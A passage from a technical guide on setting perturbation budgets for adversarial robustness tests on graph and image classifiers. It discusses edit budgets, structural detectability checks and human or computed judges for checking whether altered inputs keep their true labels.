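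An injection limit stated in nodes allows more new edges than it seems to. Each edge counts towards the degree of two nodes, so adding 5% more nodes of average degree adds about 10% more edges. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch and colleagues, 2025) instead plots accuracy against the share of edges changed, for both injection and ordinary edits. In its experiments, changing 2% of the edges by injection could halve a model's accuracy.

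### Which pairs the attacker can reach

*Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) separates fixed edges, which nobody can modify, from fragile edges, which the attacker can include or leave out. A fragile edge can be a pair of nodes that are not currently connected. The attacker can only add edges if every existing edge is fixed and the missing ones are fragile, and can only delete edges if only the existing ones are fragile. Fragile edges can also represent uncertainty in the data when there is no attacker, such as a protein interaction that a laboratory may have misread.

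With 20 fragile pairs and no budget, the attacker can choose among 2²⁰ graphs, or just over a million. A budget of three edits cuts this to 1,351.

Zügner and colleagues let an attacker add or remove an edge between two nodes only if the attacker controls at least one of them. In their indirect attacks, the attacker controls five neighbours of the target but not the target itself. On Cora, which has 2,708 nodes and 3,665,278 pairs, five attacker nodes can reach 13,525 pairs, or 0.37%.

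This rule assumes that one side can create a link alone, as when one user follows another on a social network. If a link needs the other person's consent, as a friendship does, a tester might allow new edges only between attacker nodes, plus a limited number to strangers who accept requests from anyone.

An edit budget can also restrict node pairs by their distance in the graph. In one experiment on protein graphs, Wan and colleagues allowed new edges only between nodes at most two steps apart. The attack was no less effective with this limit, and only slightly less effective when it also had to rewire edges. Their unrestricted attacks already tended to place edits close together, so the limit ruled out few of the edits they would have made.

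### Counting the edits

An undirected graph's adjacency matrix records each edge twice, so a limit on changed entries allows only half as many edge changes. Papers often describe such a limit as a number of edges, which can hide a factor of two. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) gives a 5% budget on the Cora-ML graph as 798 edge changes. Cora-ML has 7,981 edges, so 5% of them is 399, and 798 is 5% of the 15,962 matrix entries equal to 1. Stating the number of node pairs that may change alongside the percentage avoids this ambiguity.

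If each node has its own limit, adding or deleting an edge between u and v should use one unit of u's allowance and one of v's, because the edge belongs to both neighbourhoods. The counts at the nodes then add up to twice the count for the graph.

The tester also has to choose whether the budget counts differences between the original and final graphs or counts the attacker's actions. Bojchevski and Günnemann count differences, so an edge that the attacker deletes and later restores uses none of the budget. This suits an attacker who can be detected only from the finished graph. Counting actions is better if every action costs the attacker money or leaves a log entry.

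Edits may also differ in difficulty. A tester can give each pair of nodes a difficulty score cᵤᵥ and limit the total score of the pairs that change. Suppose adding a fake follower scores 1 and driving away a real one scores 20. An attacker with a budget of 40 can add 40 edges, delete two, or add 20 and delete one. A pair that scores more than the whole budget cannot change, so the scores can replace a list of fragile pairs. The scores reflect effort rather than meaning, so this budget allows 40 fake followers even though they may change what an account is.

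### Node numbering and graph edit distance

The number of entries that differ between two graphs' adjacency matrices depends on how the nodes are ordered. For example, if four accounts form the chain B–A–C–D, deleting its three edges and adding the three missing ones produces the chain A–D–B–C. All six pairs have changed, which is the largest difference possible on four nodes, but the two matrices would be identical if each listed the nodes in the order they appear along its chain.

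Graph edit distance ignores the numbering. It is the smallest number of edits that turns one graph into a copy of the other, whatever the nodes are called, and for the two chains it is 0. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, write it as

distance(A, A′) = min over all renumberings P of ‖A − P A′ Pᵀ‖₀

where ‖·‖₀ counts the entries that differ. (For undirected graphs, the count needs halving to give edges.) If nodes have features, each node takes its features along when its number changes.

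Which distance to use depends on whether the nodes have identities. If A is a particular customer, the edits moved that customer from the middle of the chain to one end and replaced all their contacts, so the tester should keep the numbering fixed and count six edits. If the graph is a molecule made of identical atoms, the numbering only reflects the order in which someone typed the atoms into a file, and the two matrices describe the same molecule.

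Most graph neural networks give the same output however the nodes are numbered. For these models, Schuchardt and colleagues show that a guarantee over matrix changes is also a guarantee over graph edit distance, and they extend such guarantees to additions and deletions with different costs. The distinction between matrix changes and graph edit distance therefore rarely affects test results for ordinary graph networks, but it matters for a model that depends on node order, such as a language model that receives the edges as a list. Renumbering alone might change that model's output, and a small matrix budget would exclude most renumberings. A budget large enough to cover them all would be worse, because it would also admit graphs with a different meaning.

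Computing the edit distance between two large graphs is very hard in general. An attack does not need to compute it, because it starts from the clean graph and can count each edit it makes. This count is never less than the true distance.

### Global and local budgets

A global budget limits edits over the whole graph, and a local budget limits the edits that touch any one node. Write A for the clean adjacency matrix, A′ for the altered one, F for the set of fragile pairs, Δ for the global budget and bᵥ for the local budget of node v. For an undirected graph, the admissible set contains every graph on the same nodes that meets three conditions:

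- A′ᵤᵥ = Aᵤᵥ for every pair outside F
- sum over pairs u < v of |A′ᵤᵥ − Aᵤᵥ| ≤ Δ
- sum over u of |A′ᵤᵥ − Aᵤᵥ| ≤ bᵥ, for every node v

Bojchevski and Günnemann wrote the original version for directed graphs, and their local limit bᵥ covers only the edges that leave v. This fits their model, in which a node's prediction depends on where random walks from that node lead. In a model that gathers information along incoming edges, the same rule would let a thousand accounts each add one edge to the same target node, if the global budget allowed it. The local limit should therefore cover the edges through which information reaches the node.

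Either limit can be absolute, such as 20 edits in total or two per node, or relative to the number of edges or the node's degree. An absolute limit suits a known attacker, such as one with 20 fake accounts. Relative limits make it easier to compare graphs of different sizes, but a fixed percentage of all edges allows more edits as the graph grows, while a typical node's degree may not increase. On ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph with about 1.17 million edges, 5% is more than 58,000 edits. Gosch and colleagues found that budgets of 1% or 2%, about 12,000 or 23,000 edits, were already very effective there.

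The next choice is what the percentage refers to. Cora has 5,278 edges, and five plausible rules give very different budgets:

| Rule | Edits allowed on Cora | As a share of its edges |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of half the summed degrees of 271 targeted nodes | 26 | 0.5% |
| 5% of edges | 263 | 5% |
| 5% of the ones in the matrix | 527 | 10% |
| 5% of node pairs | 183,263 | 3,472% |
| 0.03 × (number of nodes)² | 219,997 | 4,168% |

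The first row follows the rule from Gosch and colleagues, who scale the budget to the nodes under attack. This row assumes that the attacker targets a tenth of Cora's nodes and that those nodes have average degree. The last row follows the rule from Wan and colleagues, who used it on collections of smaller graphs, not Cora. An attacker with that budget could delete every citation in Cora and still add more than 214,000 new ones.

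In a sparse graph, a budget set as a share of node pairs allows many more edits than the same share of edges. A graph of n nodes with mean degree d has nd/2 edges but about n²/2 pairs, so a share r of the pairs is roughly rn/d times the number of edges. If the mean degree stays the same, doubling the number of nodes doubles that ratio. A budget of 3% of pairs therefore does not allow comparable attacks on two sparse graphs with the same mean degree but different sizes, because it is more permissive for the larger one.

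The rule is less extreme on small graphs, but still generous. For a graph with 20 nodes and 30 edges, 0.03n² allows 12 edits, or 40% of the edges. Wan and colleagues' attack tries a single edit first and makes more only if that fails, so it may stop well short of the limit. Setting the budget as a share of node pairs is reasonable for a dense graph. If half of all pairs already have an edge, 5% of pairs is 10% of edges. A share of edges is the better default for sparse graphs.

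### A 5% budget on Cora

Cora's nodes have a mean degree of about 3.9. A global budget of 263 edits averages less than one edit per ten nodes, but the attacker does not have to spread them evenly.

Replacing every neighbour of a node with degree 4 takes four deletions and four additions. At eight edits per node, the attacker can do this to 32 such nodes and have seven edits left. Linking the attacked nodes to one another reduces the number to six edits per node, because each new edge serves two of them, and the budget can then cover 43 nodes. A test with a budget of "5% of edges" may therefore include papers that have lost every original citation.

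In practice, when Gosch and colleagues attacked Cora-ML under only a global limit, many of the nodes that the attack broke had received more adversarial edges than they originally had neighbours. Studies that attack a single node do not usually allow changes far beyond its degree, so the researchers saw no reason to allow them when attacking many nodes at once.

Their remedy is a local budget of half the degree, rounded down. (On ogbn-arxiv they use a quarter.)

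| Degree | Edits at half the degree | Edits at a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 2 |

Each addition or deletion counts as one edit. A formula in the paper sums signed changes, which would let an addition cancel a deletion, but the algorithm counts every edit against the budgets of both endpoints. A node of degree 4 can therefore lose two neighbours, gain two, or swap one for another, and always keeps at least two of its original four.

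With both limits in place, the attacker can no longer rewrite 32 neighbourhoods. If each edit joins a targeted degree-4 node to another node with allowance to spare, the 263 edits use up the allowances of 131 targets, with one edit left over. The attacker therefore alters more neighbourhoods but changes each one less. The global limit is still necessary because the local limits alone would permit up to 2,639 edits, half the number of edges in Cora.

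Rounding down has a large effect on sparse graphs. A node of degree 1 has an allowance of zero, so the attacker cannot add or delete any of its edges, even if the node at the other end has allowance left. According to Gosch and colleagues, most nodes in Cora-ML have a degree below three, so most nodes there allow at most one edit. The attacker can still affect these nodes indirectly by editing their neighbours' edges.

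That protection may be unrealistic, because a newly opened account with one contact is often the easiest to surround with fake contacts. Wan and colleagues also found some models especially vulnerable to changes at low-degree nodes. But a single deletion leaves a degree-1 node with no neighbours, and a single addition makes half of its links false. The half-degree rule is better understood as an attempt to preserve the true label than as a description of what attackers can do. A tester worried about new accounts could allow every node at least one edit and report results for low-degree nodes separately.

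The local limit also changes the measured robustness. Gosch and colleagues attacked ordinarily trained models on Cora-ML with a budget of 25%, relative to the degrees of the targeted nodes. The models included a graph convolutional network, which combines neighbours with fixed weights, and a graph attention network, which learns each neighbour's weight.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Global limit only | Global and local limits |
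|---|---|---|---|
| Graph convolutional network | 82.5% | 38.0% | 48.5% |
| Graph attention network | 80.7% | 33.1% | 27.1% |

The convolutional network looks 10.5 points worse under the global-only test. The attention network instead looks worse under the test with the added limit. This would be impossible if both attacks had found the worst permitted graph, because adding a limit cannot permit new graphs. The less restricted attack must have missed damaging graphs that the more restricted attack found. The same reversal occurs for the attention network on Cora and on Citeseer, another citation graph.

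Allowing too wide a set of edits can also spoil training. Gosch and colleagues trained a model to resist attacks on a small social network. Without local limits, the model learned to ignore almost all of the links, which made it robust to edits but removed the reason for using a graph. It still used the links when trained with local limits.

### Added constraints on the graph's structure

An edit budget does not ensure that the altered graph looks normal. Zügner and colleagues argue that a human cannot inspect a large graph by eye, so an attack should preserve properties that an analyst might check. Their attack, Nettack, preserves the degree distribution, which in many real networks roughly follows a power law, in which the share of nodes with degree d is proportional to d^−α for some exponent α.

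The check has three steps:

1. Take all degrees above a chosen minimum from the clean graph and from the altered one.
2. Fit one power law to each graph, and another to the two sets of degrees combined.
3. Calculate Λ, which is twice the amount by which the separate fits beat the combined fit in log-likelihood. Accept the altered graph only if Λ is below about 0.004.

This threshold is so strict that two samples drawn from the same power law would fail the check 95% of the time. The researchers chose it because they assumed a suspicious analyst would rather investigate many false alarms than miss an attack. *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (2025) still uses the check to keep its attacks unnoticeable.

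It doesn't prevent rewiring, however. An edge swap leaves every degree as it was, so Λ is exactly 0 after any number of swaps. Each swap uses four edits, so the 5% budget on Cora allows 65 swaps, which replace 130 citations. Without a budget, the attacker could replace every original edge and still pass the test. Some changes in degree also leave Λ unchanged, because it depends only on how many degrees exceed the minimum and on the sum of their logarithms. For example, two nodes with degrees 2 and 8 can both move to degree 4 without affecting Λ, since 2 × 8 = 4 × 4.

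*Structack* (2021) adds a check on local clustering, which is the share of pairs of a node's neighbours that are linked. A random edge swap tends to break up the triangles these links form, so this check catches many swaps that the degree check misses. But it compares the distribution over all nodes, so replacing all of one node's neighbours hardly changes the result in a graph with thousands of nodes.

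Degree assortativity measures whether nodes tend to link to others of similar degree. It is the correlation between the degrees at the two ends of an edge, and ranges from −1 to 1. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) proposes it as a measure of an attack's impact, and criticises the habit of assuming that any small fixed budget is unnoticeable. Many edge swaps change the coefficient. But replacing edges a–b and c–d with a–d and c–b leaves it unchanged if b and d have the same degree, because each new edge joins the same pair of degrees as the edge it replaces.

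The two four-account chains have the same degrees, clustering and assortativity, even though every account has different contacts. These three checks, like any that depend only on the graph's shape, cannot detect nodes changing places.

Homophily is the tendency of linked nodes to be alike, for example papers citing others on the same topic. A homophily check uses information about the nodes as well as the graph's shape, so it can detect some of these exchanges, but it fails when homophily is averaged over a large graph. In *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked 500 papers in ogbn-arxiv. They added one edge and deleted one edge for each paper, and rewrote some of the papers' text. The accuracy of a language model classifying the papers fell from 64.6% to 23.4%, while average edge homophily moved from 0.8184 to 0.8183.

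Much of that fall came from the text edits. In their main comparison on the same graph, edge edits alone lowered accuracy to 55.6%, text edits alone to 44.3%, and both together to 22.9%. The edge edits still caused damage that did not show up in the average. Chen and colleagues prove that homophily changes little when an attack edits few edges and little text, and they present this as a guarantee of stealth. The result is equally a reason to distrust the check, because a few hundred edits can barely change an average over more than a million edges.

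Measuring homophily separately at each attacked node is more informative. If all four of a paper's neighbours share its topic and an attacker replaces one with a paper on another topic, the share of same-topic neighbours falls from 100% to 75%. A tester could cap that fall as well as the number of edits. The cap requires labels or another measure of similarity, and it would still let an attacker replace one same-topic neighbour with another.

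Whether to include any of these constraints depends on who would enforce them. The degree check compares the altered graph with a clean copy, so it restrains an attacker only if the defender keeps a clean copy and runs the comparison. If nobody does, adding the constraint excludes attacks that would succeed in practice and makes the model look safer than it is.

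## Checking that the permitted changes leave the true label unchanged

If the radius or edit budget is too small, the test leaves out changes that would fool the model but not a person. If it is too large, the test includes inputs whose true label has changed and counts correct answers on them as errors.

Suppose a clean image shows a 3. The usual scoring compares the model's answer with 3, whatever the attacker has done to the picture:

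| What the altered image shows | Model's answer | Usual score | Correct score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | Right | Right |
| 3 | 5 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 5 | 5 | Wrong | Right |
| 5 | 3 | Right | Wrong |

Inputs in the last row show over-robustness. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls such inputs invariance-based adversarial examples, because the model's answer stays the same when it should change.

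An ordinary robustness test cannot detect this failure. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) point out in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that a classifier giving every input the same answer is perfectly robust in the usual sense, since no attack can change its prediction.

In the second, less extreme example, the two classes are points on two concentric spheres with radii of 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. The classifier measures each point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates, and it is still almost 100% accurate on ordinary test data. An attacker can slide a point around the outer sphere, moving its length into the ignored coordinates, until the classifier places it on the inner sphere. The usual test finds this failure. It misses a second one, in which an attacker lengthens a point on the inner sphere in the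 ignored coordinates until it reaches the outer sphere, and the classifier's answer does not change.

To fill in the first column of the table, a tester needs a reference judge, meaning a source of true labels that does not depend on the model under test. For pictures, the judge is usually a group of people. If the tester knows the probability distribution that generated the data, the judge can be the best possible classifier, which always picks the most likely class. For a few tasks, the judge can be a program that computes the right answer exactly.

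### Digits that people read differently

Tramèr and colleagues looked for changes in the true label inside the balls commonly used on MNIST. Their automated attack uses no model. It searches the training digits of other classes for a close match to a test digit, after rotating each training digit by up to 20 degrees, shifting it by up to six pixels, and shearing or resizing it. For an l-infinity limit, the attack then moves every pixel of the test digit towards the match as far as the radius allows. For l-0, it groups the pixels that differ most into clusters and copies over only the clusters it needs. To turn an 8 into a 3, for example, it changes only the strokes that close the left side of the 8.

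One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 images each, half of them unaltered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new label.

| Permitted change | Made by | Digits with a new agreed label |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0% |
| l-0, about 26 pixels on average | Program | 55% |
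| l-infinity, 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| l-infinity, 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| l-infinity, 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| l-infinity, 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

The raters were reliable, since all of them agreed on 98 of the 100 clean digits. The gap between 37% and 88% shows how many label changes an automated search can miss, so finding few with such a search is weak evidence that the permitted set contains few.

At radius 0.3, an attacker can change the label people give to at least 21% of digits, so a classifier that always agreed with people would have a robust accuracy of at most about 79%. Because the sample had only 100 images, this limit could plausibly be as high as 86%. Yet the model of Mądry and colleagues scored 89.3% at this radius. A model can exceed the limit only by giving the original label to images that people now read as another digit. On the digits whose label had changed at 0.3, their model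 never agreed with the raters, while an undefended network agreed with them 33% of the time.

A robustness certificate does not help if the permitted changes can alter the true label. Tramèr and colleagues tested a model whose developers had proved that it would classify at least 87% of the test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated examples at that radius, the model gave the original label for 96% but agreed with the raters on only 63%. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with them on 12%. The proof is correct, but it assumes that every image within that radius keeps its true label.

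The 12% comes from images designed to change the label, so it doesn't describe a typical image in the ball. It is still a serious problem for a worst-case guarantee. If the attacker can change the label of 88% of digits and the certificate covers 87%, at least 75% of digits must be in both groups. For each of those digits, the proof guarantees that the model misclassifies some image that people can read.

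Jacobsen and colleagues describe a classifier that ignores some changes people can see. It first rounds every pixel of an MNIST image to black or white, which undoes nearly all changes of up to 0.4 because most pixels are already close to 0 or 1. An attacker can add grey strokes that turn a 1 into a legible 4, but the rounding erases them.

Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal this, because MNIST contains few faint or half-formed digits. Tramèr and colleagues also point to features that predict the class in MNIST but should not matter. The number of pixels brighter than half the range has little to do with whether a digit is an 8, yet it predicts 8s fairly well in this dataset and still does so when pixels change by up to 0.4. Training on rotated and shifted digits made models agree with people more often, but models trained on such digits to resist large changes still did worse than an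 undefended network.

Using a smaller radius in training helps only partly. Models trained against larger changes agreed less with the raters, but even training at radii below 0.1 reduced agreement compared with no defence. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies much larger changes that leave a model's answer the same, and calls it an open question whether robustness to small changes extends to these larger ones.

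### Why a better distance cannot remove both errors

A distance that matches the true label better than an l-p norm would be useful, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a perfectly aligned one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. They call a distance perfectly aligned if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class.

Anyone with a perfectly aligned distance for digits could build a perfect classifier by keeping one labelled example of each digit and giving every new image the label of the nearest example. This method never makes a mistake because the example of the right class is always closer than the other nine. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier could build a perfectly aligned distance by setting it to 0 when two inputs have the same class and to 1 when they don't.

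For photographs, common norms are a poor measure of whether a change alters the true label. Tramèr and colleagues replace a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change of l-2 length 19, and show that random noise of the same length is imperceptible. A model whose prediction stays the same under every change of that length must label the pineapple a goldfinch. Lowering the test's radius to exclude the pineapple would also exclude the noise, which should not affect the model's prediction.

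This result rules out a distance that avoids both errors for every input, but a test can be useful without one. A small enough radius around ordinary photographs contains no label changes, although it also excludes many harmless alterations. The tester can therefore keep label changes rare and accept some missed failures, provided somebody checks how often the label changes occur.

### Colour images at the usual radius

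In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found the same problem on CIFAR-10, where researchers use a radius of 8/255, smaller than the unusually large radii used for MNIST. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of those images and then the clean ones, marking each answer as high or low confidence. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

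On average, the three people recognised about 64% of the attacked images that the network got wrong. If they would also have recognised all 7,371 images that it got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their labels.

That figure is probably a little high, because people also misread some of the clean images. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the clean ones, a loss equal to roughly 6% of the whole test set. The paper's stricter count gives a similar result, with 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. It treats an image as valid if two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network, so the attack had apparently produced a recognisable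 object of another class.

Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. About a fifth of the gap between the network's original accuracy and 100% is therefore due to invalid images that the permitted changes can produce.

The exact figure is uncertain because there were only three raters, all from the research team. The study may also have missed label changes, because AutoAttack searches for images that fool the network and the raters did not look at the other 7,371 images. Someone altering CIFAR-10 images by hand, as Tramèr and colleagues did with digits, might find more label changes within 8/255.

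Label changes are also likely to matter more as models improve. An attack on an undefended network usually succeeds with a change that means nothing to people. Most such changes don't alter a robust network's prediction, so a successful attack may have to add part of another object to the image. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work which found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily. The 8/255 limit is the same for every model, but attacks on better models seem more often to produce images that no longer match their original label.

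The paper also fits curves to the results of many training runs and predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power. This matches the estimate for people, which suggests that invalid images cause the plateau. The evidence isn't conclusive, because that estimate depends on which images happened to fool one network.

Similar but weaker evidence comes from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that a lecture audience agreed with the attacker's target class when shown attacked images, including a house that the attack had changed to a road. However, the audience chose from a short list, which makes agreement easier.

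Larger radii are harder to justify because the changes they allow are more likely to alter the true label. Tramèr and colleagues cite studies in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain, and changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. They also mention defences that aim for robustness at 32/255. A model that resists every change of that size is probably insensitive to some that alter the true label.

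### A judge for graphs

People cannot check the labels of a large graph by eye, so in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch and colleagues generate artificial graphs for which they can calculate the best possible answer. They use a contextual stochastic block model, which builds a graph in three steps:

1. Toss a fair coin to give each node one of two classes.
2. Draw the node's features from a bell curve centred on the average for its class. The two averages are K standard deviations apart, so a larger K means that the features reveal more about the class.
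3. Link each pair of nodes with a probability of 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they do not.

With 1,000 nodes, the average node has about 3.2 neighbours of its own class and 0.7 of the other, which matches Cora.

The best classifier combines the features and the links. A link to a class-A node is 4.2 times as likely if the other node is also in class A, since 0.63/0.15 = 4.2. Each link to class A multiplies the odds of class A by 4.2, and each link to class B divides them by 4.2. Missing links have little effect, because the effects of missing links to the two classes nearly cancel out.

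Take a class-A node with three neighbours in class A and one in class B. Its links give odds of 4.2 × 4.2, or about 18 to 1, in favour of A. At K = 1, typical features raise this to about 29 to 1. An attacker now links the node to more members of class B:

| Links added | Odds of class A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29 to 1 |
| 1 | 6.9 to 1 |
| 2 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.4 to 1 |

After the third link, class B is more likely, so a model that still predicts A is over-robust by this standard. Removing a link to class A has the same effect as adding one to class B. Gosch and colleagues prove that no other way of editing the node's links changes the most likely class in fewer edits.

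They applied such edits to 1,000 new nodes for each of ten graphs at every value of K, and counted how often the best answer changed:

| | K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy from features alone | 59.0% | 68.4% | 83.4% | 99.3% |
| Label changed by 1 edit | 11.2% | 9.1% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| By 2 edits | 31.2% | 25.7% | 14.1% | 0.7% |
| By 3 edits | 53.8% | 46.8% | 28.8% | 1.7% |
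| By as many edits as the node's degree | 60.0% | 55.4% | 39.6% | 3.2% |
| By the degree plus two | 100% | 99.4% | 80.5% | 9.1% |

Budgets of up to a node's degree plus two are similar to those in Zügner and colleagues' tests of Nettack. At K = 1, such a budget lets the attacker change the true label of almost every node. This is rarely possible at K = 5, because the features alone identify the class and a few links cannot outweigh them.

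The percentages give the share of nodes whose true label an attacker can change. Even for these nodes, most graphs within the budget may preserve the label. But a robustness test scores the model on the worst graph the attack finds, so even a few graphs where that label is wrong can distort the result.

The same reasoning gives some support to the local budget of half the degree. Suppose a node has d neighbours, s of which share its class, and the attacker adds d/2 links to the other class. The node still has more links to its own class if s > (d − s) + d/2, which means s must exceed three quarters of d. In Cora, about 81% of the average node's neighbours share its class, so a typical node would keep more links to its own class under this budget, but one whose neighbours were already mixed would not.

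### How much measured robustness is over-robustness

Gosch and colleagues measure a model's robustness by counting how many edits each prediction withstands, dividing by the node's degree, and averaging over nodes. They do this once in the usual way and once counting only edits that leave the true label unchanged. The over-robust share is

1 − (robustness while the label is unchanged) / (robustness as usually measured)

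If a model withstands an average of one edit per neighbour, but only 0.7 while the label is unchanged, the share is 30%.

The table shows results at K = 0.5 for a budget equal to the node's degree. The weak attack links each node to the members of the other class whose features are most similar to its own. These links change the true label as quickly as any others, but they are less likely to fool a model.

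| Model | Clean accuracy | Over-robust share, weak attack | Over-robust share, Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph convolutional network | 71.5% | 30.3% | 11.4% |
| The same with label propagation | 86.1% | 20.9% | 3.6% |
| Label propagation alone | 89.2% | 13.7% | 5.4% |
| Network that ignores links | 57.2% | 35.6% | 26.4% |

Label propagation spreads known labels along the links by repeatedly replacing each node's class scores with a mixture of its neighbours' scores and its own starting scores. In the combined model, the convolutional network supplies the starting scores for nodes without a known label.

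The accuracy column suggests that much of the over-robustness comes from the convolutional network giving too little weight to the links. The best classifier using links alone would reach 89.8% accuracy, so the network is using them poorly. This leaves its predictions unchanged under some edits and also causes mistakes on clean graphs. Label propagation raises accuracy and reduces over-robustness.

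The over-robust share depends heavily on the attack. Nettack fools the convolutional network after fewer edits, often before the label has changed, so less of the measured robustness is spurious. The 30.3% is therefore close to the upper end of what a tester might see. A stronger attack would make less difference for a model that withstood every permitted edit, as the last row shows.

These results come from artificial graphs with two classes and a simple rule for forming links. Gosch and colleagues found comparable over-robustness with a second generator, in which a few nodes collect many links, as in many real networks. They also turned on Nettack's check of the degree distribution for those graphs, and it made almost no difference. This is direct evidence that a graph can pass the check after its true labels have changed.

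On real graphs, there is no such way to check whether added links change a node's true label. On Cora-ML, the researchers linked each node to more and more nodes from one other class until the neural network changed its prediction. For nodes that started with one neighbour, the median number of links added without changing the prediction was more than ten. The researchers suspect that predictions for the most resistant quarter of nodes stay the same even after the true label has changed. They cannot confirm this, because each node is a paper, and its text might justify its label regardless of which papers it cites.

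Accounting for label changes affected the rankings of models less than their scores. Under strong attacks, Gosch and colleagues got consistent rankings whether or not they accounted for label changes, but under weak attacks the order could change considerably. A conventional test with a strong attack may therefore still show which of two models is more robust, even if it overstates the robustness of both.

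Excluding changes that alter the true label can also remove a conflict between robustness and accuracy. If the permitted set includes graphs whose label has changed, robust training teaches the model to predict the original class even where another class is now more likely. Gosch and colleagues prove that, for a newly added node in their setting, the best classifier on clean data also makes no adversarial or over-robust errors. Achieving this requires a model flexible enough to represent that classifier, which an ordinary graph network may not be.

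### When the edits change the evidence but not the class

The best classifier is not always the right judge of whether the true label has changed. In the block model, a coin toss fixes a node's class before the node has any links. An attacker who adds links later can change which class is more likely given the graph, but not the class itself. Gosch and colleagues identify the class that the graph makes most likely, which is the true label only in some applications.

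A fraudster who links to honest customers is still a fraudster, so a model that keeps flagging the account is right, not over-robust. But new links can accompany a change in the true label if the class describes the node's current behaviour or the community it belongs to. When someone takes over an honest user's account and starts behaving maliciously, the new links are evidence of a real change, and the model should respond to them. Gosch and colleagues give such a takeover as a case where label propagation could help.

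The tester should therefore ask what evidence would settle a dispute about the label. If that evidence would come from an investigation or a laboratory test that does not depend on the links, no edit to the links can change the label, and any budget passes this check. Perfect robust accuracy may still be impossible, because a large budget can make a fraudster's links look exactly like an honest customer's. When the label does not depend on the links, the block-model calculation is instead useful for showing how many edits it takes to mislead a classifier that treats the links as fully reliable.

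### Labels that a program can compute

For some tasks a fixed rule determines the true label from the input, so checking the label requires neither raters nor an artificial model of the data. In *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Campi, Gosch and colleagues (2023) attack networks that count small patterns in a graph, such as triangles. Adding an edge between two nodes creates one triangle for every neighbour they share, so if a graph has seven triangles and the two nodes share two neighbours, the correct count becomes nine. The attack updates the correct count after every edit by recounting patterns only near the changed edge.

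With exact labels, a tester can choose between three admissible sets:

- Any graph within the edit budget, with the model's answer scored against the new count.
- Only graphs with the same count as the original.
- Only graphs in which the same groups of nodes form the pattern.

The second set is larger than the third because an edit can destroy one copy of a pattern and create another elsewhere.

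Campi and colleagues trained two networks on random graphs with 30 nodes. In theory, one (PPGN) can count three-node patterns and the other (I²-GNN) can count four-node patterns. An attack counted as successful if the network's rounded answer was right before the edits and wrong afterwards, and its error more than doubled. The table summarises success over budgets from 1% to 25% of the average number of edges. A score of 1 would mean that every attack succeeded even at the smallest budget.

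| Network and pattern | Any edits | Same count | Same groups of nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPGN, rings of four | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| I²-GNN, rings of four | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| I²-GNN, triangles | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Most of the failures on rings of four remain when edits cannot change the count, so they are adversarial examples in the usual sense. For triangles, however, a test that allowed only count-preserving edits would find no failures, even though the network sometimes gives a wrong answer when the number of triangles changes. If the tester can compute the new label, it is better to allow edits that change the count and score the model against that label.

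A label-preserving set can also be almost empty, and a model would then look robust only because the attacker had almost no edits to try. Of the 435 possible single edits to one of these graphs, about 205 on average left every triangle in place, but only 0.02 on average left every three-node path in place.

### A checking procedure

The check should use inputs at the edge of the admissible set, where label changes are most likely, and a judge other than the model under test. Random changes are a poor substitute, as the goldfinch example shows. The following procedure works for images and, with a different judge, for graphs.

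1. **Sample clean inputs at random** and confirm that the judge agrees with their recorded labels. If people disagree about the clean images, their disagreement about the altered ones will be hard to interpret.
2. **Push each input to the edge of the set in several ways.** One version should come from the strongest attack on the model. Another should move the input towards the nearest example of a different class, without consulting the model. It is worth having a person alter some of them by hand. For a node in a graph, use the whole budget to add links to another class or remove links to its own.
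3. **Relabel the altered inputs.** Mix them with clean ones, don't tell the raters which are which, and let them answer "cannot tell". Fix in advance how many must agree before a label counts as changed. *SCOOTER* (2025) offers a framework for human evaluation of adversarial examples that have no norm limit.
4. **Calculate the share that changed, with its uncertainty.** If no label changes in a sample of n inputs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That is 12% for 25 inputs and 1% for 300.
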